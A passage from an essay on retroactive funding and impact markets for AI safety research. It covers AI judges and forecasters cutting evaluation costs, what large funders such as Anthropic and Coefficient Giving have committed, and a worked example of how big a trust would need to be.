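AI could make this evaluation cheaper. OscarD expects that donors who pay later will have better AI systems to judge the finished work, which would save experts from spending time on applications now. Cheaper evaluation could also make small certificates more practical than they were in earlier trials, as Manifund hopes.

But grantmakers can use the same systems to evaluate grants more cheaply, which removes part of the investors' advantage. In the running example, a foundation spends $20,000 on choosing each grant, and investors who already know the teams can match it with a hit rate of only 16%. If AI cuts the foundation's cost to $2,000 per grant, the investors need 19%.

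AI may also become better than investors at predicting which projects will succeed. *Twelve essays we liked* reports that AI forecasters are on track to overtake the best humans by June 2027. If they can predict research results as accurately as they predict public events, a foundation could buy good predictions directly. Investors might still have information about a team that AI systems lack, such as whether its members work well together.

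Investors would need to know how an AI judge will score research. A foundation could choose a model and its instructions at the start and publish its scores for past research, so that investors could see what kind of work scores well. But teams could then test their reports on the same model and write whatever scores best. A newer model might be harder to game, but investors couldn't test it in advance. There may also be a conflict of interest if whoever pays for the results developed the model or owns shares in its developer.

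### What funders have promised

None of the large donor commitments described above is a binding promise to pay for safety research that somebody else has already financed. Anthropic hasn't announced a timetable for spending its fund, and its founders haven't decided how much to give to which causes. The British round paid for projects up front.

Coefficient Giving sometimes makes large grants to organisations with good track records, such as Redwood Research, and lets them decide how to use part of the money. Manifund thinks this has many of the benefits of an impact market. A team that expects such a grant has a reason to do good work now. But the grant doesn't repay whoever financed that work, so it gives outside investors no reason to fund it. Manifund has offered to help any donor who wants to try retroactive funding on a large scale, but it has little money of its own.

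Suppose Coefficient Giving put $195 million, about a fifth of what it expected to spend on AI safety in 2026, in trust to pay for 100 successful studies like the one in the running example. If investors fully trusted the promise, they would put up $100 million for 1,000 studies, less than 6% of what the eleven funders expected to give that year. They would also have to find 1,000 capable teams. The British round attracted just over 800 applications from around the world, and its reviewers chose 60.
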